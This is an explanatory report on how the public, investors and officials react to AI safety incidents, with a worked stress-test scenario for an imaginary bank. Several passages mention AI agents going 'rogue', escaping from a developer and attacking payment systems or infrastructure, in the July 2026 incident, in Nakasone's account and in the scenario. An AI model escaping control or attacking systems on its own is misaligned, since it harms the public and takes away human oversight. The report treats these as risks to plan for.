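Waiting for better evidence has its own dangers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. It cites tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when calls for more evidence helped delay regulation and protect the industries. The legal scholar Noam Kolt adds that policymakers tend to dismiss dangers that seem improbable or hard to measure. He wants them to give more weight to the worst outcomes and to try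 several kinds of rule, so that one mistaken assumption does not undermine them all.

A cheap rule can be worth passing even if it is unlikely to work. In an invented example, a serious AI accident costing $2,000 billion has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, so the expected loss is $40 billion a year. A strict law costing $10 billion a year would halve that loss if it worked, saving $20 billion, so it is worth passing if legislators think it has more than a 50 per cent chance of working. A reporting rule might cost only $0.1 billion a year and save $1 billion if it worked, so it would need more than a 10 per cent chance.

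Casper and colleagues want the first rules to help governments identify and study risks, and they list 15 regulatory goals for this purpose. Such rules partly address the worry about overreaction, because they cost little and governments would learn from them whether stricter ones are necessary. But they prevent little harm unless somebody acts on the resulting reports.

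## How the public reacts

Public alarm can push legislators towards a new law, and it can drive away a company's customers even if no law follows. The number of casualties is a poor predictor of how alarmed the public will be. The Three Mile Island accident had no detectable effect on anyone's health, yet about 140,000 people left the area within days. The governor of Pennsylvania had advised only pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, a few thousand people. By contrast, road crashes kill about 40,000 Americans a year, and hardly anyone stops driving because of them.

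### Dread, unfamiliarity and signals

In the 1970s psychologists began asking people to rate the riskiness of activities and technologies, and looked for the characteristics that explained the ratings. The psychologist Paul Slovic summarised this work in *Perception of risk* (1987). Two groups of characteristics, dread and unfamiliarity, mattered most. Dread is high when people feel unable to control a hazard, when it could kill many at once, and when the people in danger are not the ones who benefit. Unfamiliarity is high when a hazard is new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to show its effects. How strictly people wanted a hazard regulated depended mainly on dread.

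Experts' risk ratings followed the number of deaths much more closely than the public's did. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The League's members ranked X-rays 22nd, and the experts ranked them seventh.

The public's reaction to a small accident need not be a mistake, because an accident also carries information about what may come next. Slovic called this its signal potential. Suppose people think there is a 10 per cent chance that a new technology is badly designed. A bad design would cause a serious accident in one year out of five, and a good one in one year out of 200. If an accident happens in the first year, the probability that the design is bad becomes

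(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.005) = 0.82

In an invented example, a first accident raises people's estimate of the chance of another in the following year from about 2.5 to 16 per cent, regardless of how many people were hurt. A train crash changes people's estimates far less, because long records show how often trains crash.

A loss of control would probably score high on both dread and unfamiliarity. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most Americans already worried in September 2026 that AI models would act on their own to harm people. A day-long failure of a popular chatbot would be annoying but not very frightening. An AI-enabled attack would probably fall between the two, since people are used to hackers but not to attacks on this scale.

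### How concern grows or fades

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tries to explain why events that experts consider minor sometimes cause very large public reactions. ("Amplification" here refers to public responses, not the forced selling that enlarges financial losses.) News of an event passes through scientists, officials, journalists, campaigners and friends, who each leave out some details and stress others. People then respond by protesting, suing or refusing to buy, and these responses cause further losses far from the original harm.

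Concern tends to grow when coverage is heavy, when experts disagree, when the story is dramatic, and when it evokes a powerful image such as a mushroom cloud. During the Three Mile Island accident, reports included warnings that a hydrogen bubble could blow the top off the reactor within two days. Kasperson and colleagues doubted that reassuring statements could undo the effect of such messages. The July 2026 incident also had some of these features. Experts argued over whether the agents had gone "rogue", and the accepted explanation of their behaviour changed between July and August.

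The reaction can also hurt companies that did nothing wrong. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French producers celebrated at first, but total worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25 per cent. Customers had treated the producers alike, much as investors do when one company's accident lowers its competitors' share prices. A business that cannot judge the safety of AI models might likewise suspend its use of all of them after an incident at one developer.

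Precautions can add to the danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and startup are the riskiest stages of operation.

The same process can dampen concern. Kasperson and colleagues mention radon gas in homes, smoking, and driving without a seat belt as serious risks that attracted little public interest. The public could be similarly indifferent to gradual harms from chatbots.

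The theory is a weak forecasting tool. Its originators left open whether it would ever predict particular reactions, and *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (Kasperson, 2012) still described it as a conceptual framework. Because the theory allows concern either to grow or to fade, it can fit almost any outcome after the fact. It is more useful for drawing up questions, such as which experts will disagree in public and which image will dominate the news.

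### Opinion after nuclear accidents

Nuclear power has the longest record of how public opinion changes after accidents. CBS News, sometimes with the New York Times, has repeatedly asked Americans whether they approve of building more nuclear plants.

| Date of poll | Most recent major accident | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | None | 69% |
| 1979 | Three Mile Island, that spring | 46% |
| 1986 | Chernobyl, that spring | 34% |
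| 2008 | Chernobyl, 22 years earlier | 57% |
| March 2011 | Fukushima, that month | 43% |

Support was 12 to 23 percentage points lower after each accident. But the polls are years apart, so other events must account for some of the change, and we can't tell from the polls how quickly opinion recovered.

Gallup's polls give a better idea of the recovery after Fukushima. In early March 2011, just before the disaster, 57 per cent of Americans favoured nuclear energy, and the same share did a year later. Support fell to 44 per cent by 2016, a year of cheap oil and gas and no new reactor disaster, and had risen to 61 per cent by 2025. Energy prices may therefore have affected American opinion as much as Fukushima did.

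Recovery took far longer in Japan. An international poll by WIN-Gallup soon after the disaster found that support for nuclear power there had dropped from 62 to 39 per cent, although respondents gave their earlier views from memory. The newspaper Asahi Shimbun did not find a majority for restarting reactors until February 2023, almost twelve years after the accident. Planners can therefore expect opinion to recover more slowly in a country that suffers the damage than in one that only follows it in the news.

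An accident can also make people dread a technology more but rate its severity lower. *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power* (McDaniels, 1988) reports this pattern for nuclear power, based on two surveys from just before and just after the accident. People may have expected a reactor explosion to kill thousands at once, whereas Chernobyl killed about 30 people in the first months. The surveys were small, so the result is only suggestive.

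### Have AI incidents changed opinion?

In December 2025, before the July incident, 60 per cent of Americans already wanted more AI regulation. By October 2026, 66 per cent did, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator is a polling project run by Democratic firms, but 61 per cent of Republicans agreed, as did 62 per cent of frequent AI users. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, a change of more than about four points is unlikely to be chance, so the rise is probably real. But it is small for a period that included Mythos, the July incident and the industry leaders' warnings.

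The importance people attach to AI has changed much more. Navigator Research asked respondents to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share choosing AI rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 11 per cent in August 2026, 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in October. A serious incident may therefore mainly make people care sooner about what they already want. Even in October, far more respondents chose inflation (61 per cent) than AI.

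The timing makes it hard to attribute this increase to the July incident. At most, the incident caused the four-point rise between December and August and, after the technical reports appeared on 26 August, some of the later gains. The September warnings from Amodei and Altman and the election campaign are at least as plausible causes of those later gains.

Comparing results from different pollsters is not a good way to fill the gap. On 16 September, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a poll in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast. Three weeks later, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Scripps News, 2026) reported a figure of 64 per cent from another poll. Opinion probably did not move 14 points in that time. The first poll covered voters and the second covered Americans in general, and the questions may also have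 differed.

Poll results also depend on how the question is asked. *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (MediaPost, 2026) reported that 74 per cent of voters in October wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. But when Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they trusted most to regulate AI, only 33 per cent chose a new federal agency, while 48 per cent chose independent experts. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) also described strong support for an agency on 20 July, the day before OpenAI's admission. A campaigner who quoted only the October figure could easily mistake an opinion that predated the incident for a reaction to it.

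#### Surveys and experiments

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that "AI requires regulation". Those who saw AI as a high risk agreed more strongly, as did those who knew more about it. Political ideology and trust in government made no clear difference. The study also included an experiment that varied the features of proposed rules to find out which ones people preferred.

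*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), based on a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans, also found that people who perceived more risk were more willing to slow AI development or ban some advanced systems. In this survey, people who trusted government more did tend to support regulation more. The two results may differ because the questions differed, since agreeing that AI needs rules commits a person to much less than supporting a ban.

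Both studies suggest that an incident would raise support for regulation if it made AI seem riskier. But they show only that people who see AI as riskier tend to support regulation more, and neither study included an account of an incident. To test the effect directly, researchers could show a news report of an incident to a randomly chosen half of the sample. If 66 per cent of the other half supported regulation, each half would need about 1,350 people to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-percentage-point effect. The researchers would also have to question people again weeks later, because the effect of a frightening story may not last.

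The closest real case with repeated polls is from March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In late 2017, the American Automobile Association (AAA) had found that 63 per cent of American drivers would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. The figure was 73 per cent in April 2018 and still 71 per cent the following January. With about 1,000 respondents in each poll, a ten-point rise is well outside the margin of error. But it was smaller than the 15-point fall during 2017, from 78 to 63 per cent, which happened without any comparable event.

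### What people do

People often tell pollsters that they are alarmed but carry on as before. In March 2018 newspapers reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, and a campaign urged people to delete their accounts. In a Pew Research Center survey that summer, 26 per cent of American users said they had deleted the Facebook app from their phones in the past year. But Facebook's daily users in the United States and Canada rose from 184 million at the end of 2017 to 185 million in the first half of 2018. Some of those who deleted the app had presumably reinstalled it or kept using the website.

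Individual subscribers could leave an AI service more easily than a social network, because their friends do not need to move with them. A business that has built a model into its software would find it harder to leave. Planners should therefore estimate losses separately for the two groups, using data on cancellations and usage rather than opinion polls wherever possible.

Even a minority of customers can endanger a bank by withdrawing their money, as the run on Silicon Valley Bank showed. Before 1 January 2000, many people feared that old computers would misread the date and disrupt payments, so the US Federal Reserve planned to hold an extra $50 billion in banknotes in case worried customers wanted cash. Banks did not run short, and much of the extra cash people had withdrawn came back in January. The Federal Reserve could prepare because it knew the date in advance, but an AI incident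 would probably give banks no time to order more notes.

The following three cases show how organisations, commentators and voters behaved when AI was in the news. None is an AI safety incident in the strict sense, but each gives planners evidence about how people react.

### Closing before an attack: the PHP flaws

On Wednesday 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two serious flaws. Researchers had found the flaws with the help of AI, and details had leaked before the fixes were ready. Organisations around the world took services offline before anyone had confirmed a successful attack.

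AsiaOne's *Hacking attempts surge as companies, governments rush to patch PHP flaws* (2026) lists some of the closures. In Japan, the bank Mitsubishi UFJ, the broker Nomura and the airline ANA suspended some online services, and the National Tax Agency took its service down. Finland's state IT provider, Valtori, shut the government's public web services. It said that a break-in had not caused the interruption and that restoring everything could take days or weeks.

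Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, counted thousands of break-in attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and millions by the next day. But German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen one succeed by 22 October, according to *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). Experts said in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) that most of the published attack methods worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. The security company Sophos reported a successful attack and then retracted the report.

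By 28 October, hackers had compromised 24 firewalls in four countries and entered a network linked to the US government, according to *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026). There was still no sign of the mass attack that people had feared.

People still dispute whether the closures were an overreaction. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria". Few attacks succeeded, but that doesn't settle the question, because the closures and rapid repairs may have prevented others. Officials also had to decide without knowing how hard the flaws were to exploit. Germany's cybersecurity agency had expected attackers to move much faster than they did, and one researcher said his team had built a working attack in less than a day.

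A fairer test would compare organisations that closed with similar ones that stayed online while installing the fixes. This comparison may be possible because the Chinese cloud provider Tencent Cloud told customers to update but did not call for widespread shutdowns.

In a scenario based on this case, at least one service should close before any attack succeeds, and the closures should cause harm of their own. They can also spread alarm. A customer who cannot reach a bank's website does not know whether the bank is being careful or has lost control of its systems, so the bank needs another way to tell customers why the site is down.

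The public may also misunderstand AI's role in an incident. *Websites shut down globally after AI finds flaw* (Eadicicco and Ziady, 2026) covers a case in which AI helped researchers find weaknesses that had existed for years. The headline is accurate, but a hurried reader could conclude that AI had broken the websites.

### Suspecting the wrong cause: the November outages

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, technical failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. People began to suspect AI, but the government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were linked or caused by a cyberattack, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026).

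A cluster of unrelated failures is less surprising than it looks. Suppose large outages happen independently at an average of one a week, a rate invented for illustration. The chance of five or more in a given week is only about 0.4 per cent, but the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 17 per cent. People notice the bad week and look for a single explanation. Three weeks after the PHP emergency, AI was an obvious candidate.

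The suspicion had some basis. Organisations were rushing to fix flaws that AI had found, and the director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to this kind of work. Microsoft said that AI did not cause its failure. So AI had contributed indirectly to at least one outage, which is very different from a model going out of control or a hacker using one to attack several institutions at once.

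Officials in a similar position would find it hard to issue a simple denial, because AI was involved in one of the failures. Saying only that AI was involved would mislead people about the others. A good scenario would give participants several failures with different causes, let the rumour of a single attack spread first, and make them decide what to say before the investigations are complete. It should also include the consequences of acting on the rumour, such as switching off a model that had nothing to do with the failures.

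### Older grievances: the data-centre votes

Local communities in ten American states voted on 41 measures about data centres on 3 November 2026. Voters favoured restriction in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The exception appears to be Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected additional reviews of industrial projects, including data centres. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois seven. Some communities banned data centres outright, while others banned only those using more than 25 megawatts. Several of the measures were advisory.

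The votes hurt AI companies, and fear of further limits on building probably started the sell-off of 5 November. But voters' complaints were about electricity, water, noise and land, not AI safety. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also mentions local control. In some places the campaigns began long before the events of 2026. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) connects the results to anger over pollution and utility costs, and to a fight that Black environmental organisers had waged for years.

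A result of 40 out of 41 also exaggerates how unpopular data centres are across the country. Most of these votes took place where a project or local opposition had already made data centres an issue, and a town that was happy with its data centre had little reason to hold a vote. Opposition was still widespread in Ohio, where a Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71 per cent of people favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres.

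An AI safety incident could give such a movement a new argument and new allies, even if the incident had nothing to do with electricity or water. People worried about rogue agents could support a halt to construction alongside people worried about their electricity bills, even though the two groups want different things. The companies' opponents would already have local organisations, draft measures and experience of winning votes. A planner estimating the effect of an incident on Ohio's next vote should therefore count only the support beyond the 71 per cent who already wanted a halt.

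## How an incident scenario is built

A bank that wants to prepare for an AI safety incident must combine the likely reactions of investors, officials and customers into one course of events. The usual method comes from the oil company Shell, as recounted in *Scenarios* (1985) by Pierre Wack, who ran Shell's scenario team from 1971 to 1981. An early trial in France combined two obvious uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would open up the oil market. The four resulting scenarios were tidy but did not help managers make decisions.

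Wack's team then separated what was uncertain from what was already bound to happen. For example, after heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, anyone can work out when the water will reach the towns downstream. For oil, the team studied what each producing country would gain by selling more. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, and Iran's reserves would start to shrink, so both had a motive to hold back. A steep price rise was therefore coming, although nobody knew when, and it happened in October 1973.

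Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's most important decision centres had acted on the scenarios his team presented in 1972. He was describing his own work, so the failures he admits are more credible than the successes he reports.

### The procedure

For an AI incident, the method comes down to seven steps.

1. Choose the decision that the scenario should inform. "What would a rogue AI do to us?" is too vague. "Should we pay for a second payment provider?" tells planners which details they need to work out.
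2. Choose the trigger (a loss of control, an AI-enabled attack or an accidental failure) and fix its date. The date makes some consequences certain. If payments stop the day before payday, wages will be late.
3. Decide who learns what, and when. In the July 2026 incident, a tool at OpenAI had flagged suspicious activity more than three weeks before the public learned of the company's role. People in the scenario should act only on what they would know at the time. Planners should also consider motives: a payment company with weak defences would rather blame a brilliant AI than its own passwords.
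4. Trace how the harm spreads, through falling prices, borrowed money, failed payments or worried customers, and keep only the routes that reach the organisation making the decision.
5. List the official responses, with the legal power behind each and the time it takes.
6. Mark the branch points, where events could go either way and the difference would change the decision. Each two-way branch doubles the number of paths, so three branches make eight. Wack later thought that even six scenarios had been "far too many".
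7. Choose indicators, meaning early signs of which branch events are taking. Each needs a threshold and a named person who will act on it.

### Turning the story into numbers

A bank's financial model cannot use a sentence such as "customers lose confidence". It needs an amount and a date.

| Part of the story | Input to the model | Effect on the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Investors sell AI shares | Percentage fall in price | Fall × value of shares held |
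| Lenders become cautious | Rise in credit spreads | Rise × duration × value of bonds held |
| A payment provider fails | Days of outage | Days × daily cost |
| Customers move their money | Share of deposits withdrawn | Share × total deposits |

A credit spread is the extra interest a company pays on its debt compared with a government. When spreads rise, existing company bonds lose value, and a bond's duration measures how sensitive its value is to that rise. If spreads rise by 2 percentage points, bonds with a duration of four years lose about 8 per cent of their value (4 × 2).

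The inputs also have to be consistent with each other. A ten-day outage in which no customer moves any money is not believable, and neither is a panic in which the bank sells its bonds at the previous day's prices.

#### How severe should it be?

No AI incident has yet disabled a national payment provider, so planners have no past case to show how severe one would be. The European Central Bank (ECB) distinguishes two ways of judging the severity of an economic scenario. Backward-looking measures compare the scenario with past events. Forward-looking measures estimate how far out it lies in the range of possible outcomes, which also tests whether it is plausible. Forward-looking measures need a statistical model of what could happen, and such models hardly exist for AI incidents.

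A practical way to build a scenario is to find a precedent for each part. Silicon Valley Bank lost about a quarter of its deposits in a day. The American government's order against Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, while the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted 20 months. A planner can pick a mild and a severe value from such a range and check whether they lead to different decisions.

Setting every input at its worst value can produce an absurdly unlikely scenario. Suppose three inputs each have a one in 20 chance of being as bad as assumed. If they were independent, all three would be that bad together only one time in 8,000. In a real crisis they would tend to worsen together, so the true chance lies between one in 20 and one in 8,000. Calculation alone can't narrow that range enough, so planners should explain in the scenario's story why the inputs would move together.

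### A payment attack on a mid-sized bank

This example uses an imaginary bank with illustrative figures. It has $40 billion of deposits, $6 billion of other borrowing and $4 billion of capital. It holds $5 billion in cash at the central bank, $5 billion of government bonds, $2 billion of company bonds and $38 billion of loans. Weighted by risk, these assets come to $25 billion, so its capital ratio is 4 ÷ 25, or 16 per cent. The central bank would lend it $4.8 billion against the government bonds. Together with its cash, this gives it $9.8 billion of liquidity, or money it can pay out at short notice.

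The managers must decide whether to pay for a second payment provider and whether to lodge the government bonds with the central bank in advance, so that the bank could borrow against them within hours.

At 8 a.m. on the last Thursday of the month, the day before many companies pay wages, an attack disables the payment provider that the bank shares with 30 other banks. Card payments and instant transfers stop. The attackers are criminals using AI agents, but nobody knows this yet. By evening, news sites are blaming an agent that has escaped from an AI developer, as in July 2026.

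The scenario has two branch points. Investigators either find the cause quickly or argue about it for months, and officials either suspend the AI services under suspicion or leave them running.

| Time | Cause found quickly | Cause disputed | If officials suspend AI services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Payments stop and the press blames an escaped agent | The same | No order yet |
| Week 1 | Payments resume on day 4, and police identify a criminal group on day 5 | The provider rebuilds its systems, and security firms contradict one another | An order on day 3 switches off the model the press has blamed |
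| Month 3 | Most customers have returned | Payments resumed on day 11, but many companies have moved their main account | The order ended after two weeks if police found the cause, and is ending after 12 if they did not |
| Year 1 | Supervisors tighten rules for payment providers | Courts are deciding who pays, and legislators are debating a law on AI agents | Some borrowers that relied on the model have failed |

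The dispute prolongs the outage because the provider cannot be sure that the intruder has gone. It could also be hard to resolve because both sides are partly right, and investigators would find both criminals and a runaway AI. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, described such a case in Axios' *What a catastrophic AI cyberattack will look like* (2026), where a group with a second-rate model loses control of its agents and they attack critical infrastructure.

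#### Does the bank run out of cash?

Companies hold half of the bank's deposits and can still order large transfers through the central bank's payment system, which the attack has not affected. A company that has to pay its staff on Friday will move money to a bank with a different provider, even if it has no doubts about this bank's health. The bank is also due $0.1 billion a day in card receipts, which will not arrive until the provider recovers.

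In the table, "withdrawn" is the total that customers have taken out and not returned. All amounts are illustrative, in billions of dollars.

| Time | Quick: withdrawn | Quick: liquidity left | Disputed: withdrawn | Disputed: liquidity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.4 (1%) | 9.3 | 0.4 (1%) | 9.3 |
| Week 1 | 1.6 (4%) | 8.2 | 5.6 (14%) | 3.5 |
| Month 3 | 0.4 (1%) | 9.4 | 7.2 (18%) | 2.6 |
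| Year 1 | 0 | 9.8 | 4.8 (12%) | 5.0 |

In the disputed branch, the bank needs $6.3 billion in the first week: $5.6 billion for withdrawals and $0.7 billion to cover the missing receipts. It has only $5 billion in cash. It survives if it can borrow the other $1.3 billion against its government bonds within days, but it stops paying its customers if the paperwork takes a fortnight. Lodging the bonds beforehand costs little, so the managers can decide to do it without knowing how likely the attack is.

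The treasurer also needs a rule that works while the cause is unknown, such as borrowing from the central bank as soon as companies withdraw $1 billion in a day. Other indicators would show which branch of the scenario is unfolding, such as whether the provider has given a restart time and whether two independent investigators agree on the cause.

#### How much does it lose?

The next table adds up the bank's first-year losses, in millions of dollars. These figures are also illustrative, and they leave out the bank's ordinary profits and any later recovery in bond prices.

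| Loss | Quick, no suspension | Quick, 2-week suspension | Disputed, no suspension | Disputed, 12-week suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | 15 | 15 | 50 | 50 |
| Loans to small firms | 20 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Company bonds | 40 | 40 | 160 | 160 |
| Replacing deposits | 10 | 10 | 150 | 150 |
| AI suspension | 0 | 20 | 0 | 210 |
| Total | 85 | 105 | 420 | 630 |
| Capital ratio afterwards | 15.7% | 15.6% | 14.3% | 13.5% |

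The sums behind the rows are simple:

- The outage costs $5 million a day in compensation and lost fees, for three days or ten.
- Shops and other small firms that cannot take payments fail to repay 0.5 or 1.5 per cent of $4 billion in loans.
- Credit spreads rise by 0.5 or 2 percentage points, so company bonds with a duration of four years lose 2 or 8 per cent.
- The bank paid 1 per cent on the deposits it lost and gives up or pays 3.5 per cent on the money that replaces them. The difference of 2.5 per cent applies to an average of $0.4 billion or $6 billion over the year.
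- A suspension costs $5 million a week, because staff have to take over fraud checks and customer service. The bank also loses 1 or 15 per cent of $1 billion lent to companies that depend on the suspended model.

None of the four paths comes close to exhausting the bank's capital, but in the branch where the cause is disputed, the bank runs out of cash in the first week and has to borrow. That dispute adds $335 million to the bank's costs even if no AI service is suspended, whereas a two-week suspension ordered by the government adds $20 million. These results depend on the invented inputs, above all the assumption that a dispute would drive away 14 per cent of deposits in a week. If it drove away 10 per cent, the bank's cash would last.

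If disputes are this costly, faster official information is worth a lot to a bank. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers write a "national security case" before they release a frontier model, explaining why it poses no unacceptable danger. They would then have 24 hours to report any event that weakens a claim in it. A government agency would coordinate containment and could order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. Under such a law, a developer that found its model in the criminals' hands on day 2 would have to tell the government by day 3, which might end the dispute in the first week. But the proposal covers only models already released to the public, so it would not help if the agents really had escaped from an internal test.

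### Working backwards from failure

A reverse stress test begins with the failure and looks for events that would cause it. The imaginary bank stops paying when its liquidity reaches zero. This happens at the end of the first week if $0.7 billion of receipts are missing and customers have withdrawn $9.1 billion, or 23 per cent of deposits. If the bank cannot borrow against its bonds in time, withdrawals of $4.3 billion, or 11 per cent, are enough. The managers can then ask what would make customers withdraw 11 per cent of deposits in a week, which is easier to discuss than how frightening an AI incident might be. Silicon Valley Bank lost more than twice that share in a day, so they could not dismiss such a loss as impossible.

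In 2026 the ECB used the method to examine geopolitical risk. It told banks to design a scenario that would reduce their main capital ratio by 3 percentage points. Each bank therefore had to identify its own vulnerabilities, whereas in an ordinary stress test the supervisor supplies the scenario and the bank calculates the loss.

For the imaginary bank, 3 per cent of $25 billion is $750 million, which is $120 million more than the worst path costs. The cost would reach $750 million if losses on loans to AI-dependent companies were 27 per cent instead of 15, or if credit spreads rose by 3.5 points instead of 2. A reverse stress test has many such answers, so managers have to judge which is most believable and whether one event could cause several at once.

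The ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* reports that some banks translated shocks into effects on capital and liquidity inconsistently, and that their planned countermeasures could be more realistic. A countermeasure that works when one bank is in trouble may fail when many are. The bank in the example could not count on borrowing from other banks, because 30 of them have lost the same payment provider.

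### Published scenario sets

Most published scenarios that planners could reuse cover only part of the chain from an AI incident to a bank's losses. The scenarios supervisors know best may be the four in Kerbl's workshop paper for the European Systemic Risk Board. They differ in how fast AI advances and whether it makes money.

| Scenario | Main danger to banks | Suggested protection |
|---|---|---|
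| Moderate AI | Fake videos and recordings that manipulate markets | Capital and liquidity, quick official denials, detection tools |
| Fast and powerful AI | Layoffs and business failures, so borrowers default | Capital, and rules that do not block adaptation |
| Human-level AI or superintelligence | Loss of control and international conflict outweigh financial concerns | Mostly outside financial supervisors' remit |
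| AI winter | AI fails to earn a return, and share prices fall | Capital and liquidity, and knowing who financed the boom |

Kerbl's moderate scenario contains the most useful detail for an incident planner. In it, a forged recording shows a visibly distressed chief risk officer telling regulators about an unexpected loss at a major bank. The forger could publish the recording, or make the source of the selling harder to trace by sending it privately to a few large shareholders. A forged confession by the provider's chief executive on day 2 would be an easy and realistic complication to add to the payment scenario.

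But the four scenarios describe whole eras, and an incident takes days, so a payment attack could happen in any of them. They also overlap. Kerbl notes that AI could transform the economy and still fail to reward its investors, so it would be a mistake to assign the scenarios probabilities that add up to 100 per cent. The scenarios are dated too. Kerbl wrote in 2025 that the world was already in the moderate scenario and placed autonomous agents doing a broad range of mental work in the fast one, but agents have since broken into companies by themselves.

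*Bank Stress Testing* (Harrald, 2025) instead lists 30 separate shocks for banks. The first five include a digital bank run, a social media panic and exclusion from a payment system. An AI incident could cause all three in the same week, so a bank that tested them separately would underestimate the strain on its cash. The Bank of England plans to include threats from frontier AI in its 2027 test of banks' operations, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

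Security experts have concentrated on what triggers an incident. Several of the seven Axios consulted pointed to water and electricity, and Nakasone expected runaway agents to hit something poorly protected, such as water or food supplies. Payment companies are usually better defended, so an attack that begins at a water utility may be more likely than the one described above. Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, warned that AI could also strike backup systems, in which case a second payment provider might fail along with the first.

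Jen Easterly, who used to lead the US cybersecurity agency, expected attackers to feed false data to automated systems rather than invent a dramatic new kind of attack. The systems would then do harm while working exactly as designed. A planner would struggle to write "day 1" of this scenario because nobody would notice the attack begin.

### Why detailed scenarios seem likely

Adding a detail to a scenario can never make it more probable, because the probability that events A and B both happen is at most the probability that B happens. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often judge the more detailed scenario to be more probable, an error called the conjunction fallacy.

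In a 1982 experiment, students estimated the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the following year. Their average answer was 2.2 per cent. Other students estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood, and their average was 3.1 per cent, although any flood caused this way would also count in the first question.

Experts made the same mistake at a forecasting conference where most participants were professional analysts. One group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14 per cent. Another group put the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a break at 0.47 per cent. The invasion made the break easier to believe by supplying a reason for it.

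Readers can easily make this error with the payment scenario. "Runaway AI agents disable a payment provider and the bank loses 14 per cent of its deposits" may sound more likely than "the bank loses 14 per cent of its deposits in a week", even though the second includes every possible cause.

Tversky and Kahneman also warned that scenarios lead people to favour a chain of likely steps over an outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways. A scenario with five steps, each 80 per cent likely once the previous one has happened, has a 33 per cent chance of happening in full. A payment provider that could fail in 20 unrelated ways, each with a 2 per cent chance, is equally likely to fail. Planners are likely to prepare for the five-step scenario and neglect the 20 possible faults because the scenario makes a better story.

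Two changes to the question sharply reduced the error. When the researchers asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent of students gave the second group the higher figure. That share fell to 25 per cent when the researchers asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, and to 11 per cent when students also had to estimate the number of men over 55 first.

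A planner can apply both remedies by asking experts, "In how many of the next 100 years would an attack stop this provider for more than three days? In how many of those would the cause still be in dispute a week later?" The answers will be more consistent but may still be wrong. Students know roughly how common heart attacks are, but nobody has comparable experience of AI incidents.

The two psychologists thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and checking that an outcome is feasible, but misleading as the main way to judge its probability. The safest arrangement is probably to have one group write the scenario and another, which has not spent weeks on it, estimate the outcome's probability.

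### Copying the last crisis

Planners also tend to prepare for what has just happened. In the ECB's test, banks could invent any geopolitical scenario that would reduce their capital by enough. They often chose military conflict or disruption to supply chains and energy, according to ABBL, the Luxembourg bankers' association. Europe had experienced all of these since 2022. The choices may still have been sensible, since recent dangers can persist, but they suggest that letting banks invent their own scenarios is not enough to produce new ideas. The payment scenario has the same weakness, because its escaped agent is taken directly from events in July 2026.

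One remedy is to have a computer search for some of the scenarios. Aikman, Angotti and Budnik (2024), in *Stress Testing with Multiple Scenarios*, assess banks against many plausible economic scenarios and look for those that push a particular bank towards its worst results. This can reveal a weakness that no recent crisis has exposed. However, the search can only combine variables already in the model, and few banking models include the suspension of an AI service.

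Wack had two remedies that need no computer. The first was to describe the future that managers found comfortable and list everything it required. Shell's version, which became known as the "three-miracles" scenario, needed huge oil discoveries in every region at once, producers willing to drain their reserves for the benefit of consumers, and no war or accident that called for spare supplies. Managers who had expected business as usual could see how unlikely it was. For the imaginary bank, a calm week after the attack requires the provider's backups to survive, investigators to agree within days, and companies to leave their money in place while they cannot pay their staff.

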